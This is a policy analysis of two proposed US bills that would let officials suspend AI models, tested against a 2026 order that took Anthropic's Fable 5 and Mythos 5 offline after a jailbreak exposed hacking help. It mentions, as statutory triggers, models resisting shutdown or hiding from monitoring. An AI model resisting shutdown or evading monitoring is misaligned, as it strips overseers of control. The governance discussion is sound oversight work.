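A single official can act faster than a committee. The Kill Switch bill gives the decision to the Homeland Security Secretary, who works through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. FRONTIER gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult a new under secretary for AI security. In both bills, the deciding Secretary can ignore the advice.

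Requiring another department to agree would make a hasty or vindictive order less likely, but could delay an order by hours during an attack. A compromise would let the Secretary act alone for the first three days, but require CAISI to put its technical view in writing before the order could continue. The Secretary could still overrule CAISI, but would have to do so openly.

Giving the decision to a judge, as Anthropic's draft does, is the strongest protection against abuse. Judges can move quickly, but few know much about hacking, and a judge who wasn't sure would probably leave the model online. That default is dangerous when a mistake could kill thousands of people, though it is reasonable when only money is at stake.

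### Milder steps and narrower orders

Officials often won't need to shut down the whole model. In June the government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until it had a better filter. Anthropic already does this with requests that Fable 5 blocks. The change would have annoyed programmers looking for bugs, but it wouldn't have affected a company using Fable 5 to translate documents.

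The Kill Switch bill requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. FRONTIER lets the Secretary limit a restriction to certain people, uses or means of access, or to the time when a particular safeguard is missing. It doesn't require the narrowest order that would work, though it requires the Secretary to lift any part that is no longer needed. It would be better to combine the proportionality rule with these limited restrictions. Officials should have to explain why a milder step would not be enough, but they should not have to try every milder step first, since an attacker could use the time.

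An order can also be too narrow to work. If it bound only the developer, copies might keep running on a cloud reseller's servers. FRONTIER also binds anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer break it. Unless the order makes an exception, it covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's answers. This stops a company from re-releasing a suspended model under a new name, but it could also delay a repaired version. The order should therefore allow the company to test and submit a repair during the suspension.

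Shutting down a model could itself be dangerous if a hospital or electric utility relies on it. The Kill Switch bill requires DHS to consider this when it writes the rules for off switches, but not for individual orders. It also requires the company to notify users, as soon as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them.

### Reasons, expiry and return

Under FRONTIER, every order would have to describe the danger, the criteria for lifting the order, and any repair that could solve the problem. The company could apply at any time for the order to be lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. If the company had met the criteria, the Secretary would have to lift the order.

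This would be much better than the June letter, which stayed in force until Commerce chose to lift it. Officials also reportedly settled for less than they had first demanded. With written criteria, Anthropic could have started work on the right repair that night, and its customers would have had some idea how long to wait.

The Kill Switch bill is much weaker here because it sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for the model's return. DHS could therefore leave an order in place long after the company had solved the problem. The bill does require the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which investigators would need to work out what happened. FRONTIER's emergency section has no similar requirement.

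Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the details of a working jailbreak would help attackers. FRONTIER would require final orders to be published with sensitive details removed, and every order to be sent to Congress within three days. But it would not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so one that expired without becoming final might never become public. A short notice naming the model, the legal grounds and the expiry date would not help attackers.

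### Should the government pay for a mistaken suspension?

Neither the Kill Switch bill nor FRONTIER's emergency section compensates companies for a suspension. Paying them would make officials think harder about the cost of an order and make companies less afraid to launch useful models. But it might also make officials hesitate when they need to act, and it would be strange to pay a company for stopping a product that really was dangerous.

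Limited compensation would avoid most of these problems. The government could pay only if it failed to justify the order at a hearing, and only for direct costs up to a fixed limit. Some of the money should go to business customers, because they can lose a lot and have no control over the fault. A small software company like Legion LegalTech might need help within weeks, long before a court could decide exactly how much it had lost.

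### The June 2026 order under two of the bills

The Kill Switch bill would almost certainly not have allowed the order. Anthropic was large enough for the bill to cover it, but Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from monitoring or caused a disaster. Amazon's researchers had got it to help them find software flaws during their own tests. DHS might have argued that a jailbroken model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the bill's exemption for testing would still have applied. The suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would not have been enough either, unless the group had used it to cause great harm.

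FRONTIER would have allowed an order, at least temporarily. On June 12, officials could have made a preliminary determination that the technique might unlock Mythos's hacking abilities, which could contribute to a billion-dollar attack. They would have needed evidence that such an attack was impending, not just possible. It is doubtful that they had it, given the thin evidence described in public, though they may have had secret intelligence.

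Lutnick would then have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the fault, or explain in writing why he couldn't. The call that allowed 90 minutes to take both models down might not have counted, because Anthropic says the government gave no details of the threat. If he had issued a provisional order anyway, events could have gone like this:

| Date | What the July FRONTIER text would have required |
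|---|---|
| June 12 | An order stating its preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting it |
| June 15 | A copy to Congress by this date |
| June 22 | The last day for Anthropic to ask for a hearing |
| July 12 | A decision by this date, if Anthropic had asked on the first day |
| July 27 | Expiry, unless Lutnick had already issued a final order |

A final order against Fable 5 would have been hard to defend. FRONTIER counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available, and weaker public models had matched what Amazon got from Fable 5. Officials would have needed evidence that the technique could do more than Amazon had shown.

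They would have had a better case for restricting Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But only selected partners had Mythos 5, so an order could have removed a suspicious partner without cutting off the rest. FRONTIER would also have let Lutnick restrict foreign nationals as a group, but Anthropic still couldn't have identified them.

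The real suspension ended on June 30, before FRONTIER would have required a decision on even the earliest possible hearing request. The bill would have given Anthropic better information, but would not necessarily have brought the model back sooner.

### Protecting a company the government dislikes

Rozenshtein described the June order as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". At the time, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, though officials denied that any were comparable. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether that denial was a technical judgement or an excuse.

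Amodei had asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" only days earlier. The simplest would be to require officials, whenever they suspend one model, to test the leading alternatives for the same fault and explain any difference in treatment. They might then find several models equally dangerous and suspend them all, which would be fairer but much more disruptive. Officials should also record which companies contacted them about the model, since a rival or business partner may have its own reasons to complain.

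A court has to be able to enforce these duties, and here FRONTIER is weaker than it looks. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would hold the first hearing. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. That exception might not help a company that accepted the law but believed a particular order was punishment for criticising the president. A Secretary could take such a company's best model offline for up to 45 days and then let the order expire without having to defend it in court.

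The Kill Switch bill handles this better. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and if DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, and nothing in the bill would make it wait for DHS first. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a company could not put a dangerous model back online just by suing.

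Judges could review the order within days, though some supporters of a strong power will object that this is too little time to assess secret intelligence or technical evidence. Judges already handle classified evidence, and at this stage they would only have to decide whether officials had a reasonable basis for the order and had followed the rules. The model would stay offline during the review, so a court that took a week would not add to the danger.

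Unlike the Kill Switch bill, FRONTIER would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order under another law would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground, so officials could no longer avoid the deadlines and the hearing by sending an export-control letter.

Officials might still be able to avoid these limits by giving a different reason for an order. Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence uses in certain countries, not an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could have pointed to Sacks's public claim that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and asked a court to examine the government's real motive. Courts are often reluctant to do that in national security cases. Congress could avoid the argument over motive by requiring the same expiry date, written reasons and court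 review for any federal order that takes a widely used model offline, whatever law officials cite.
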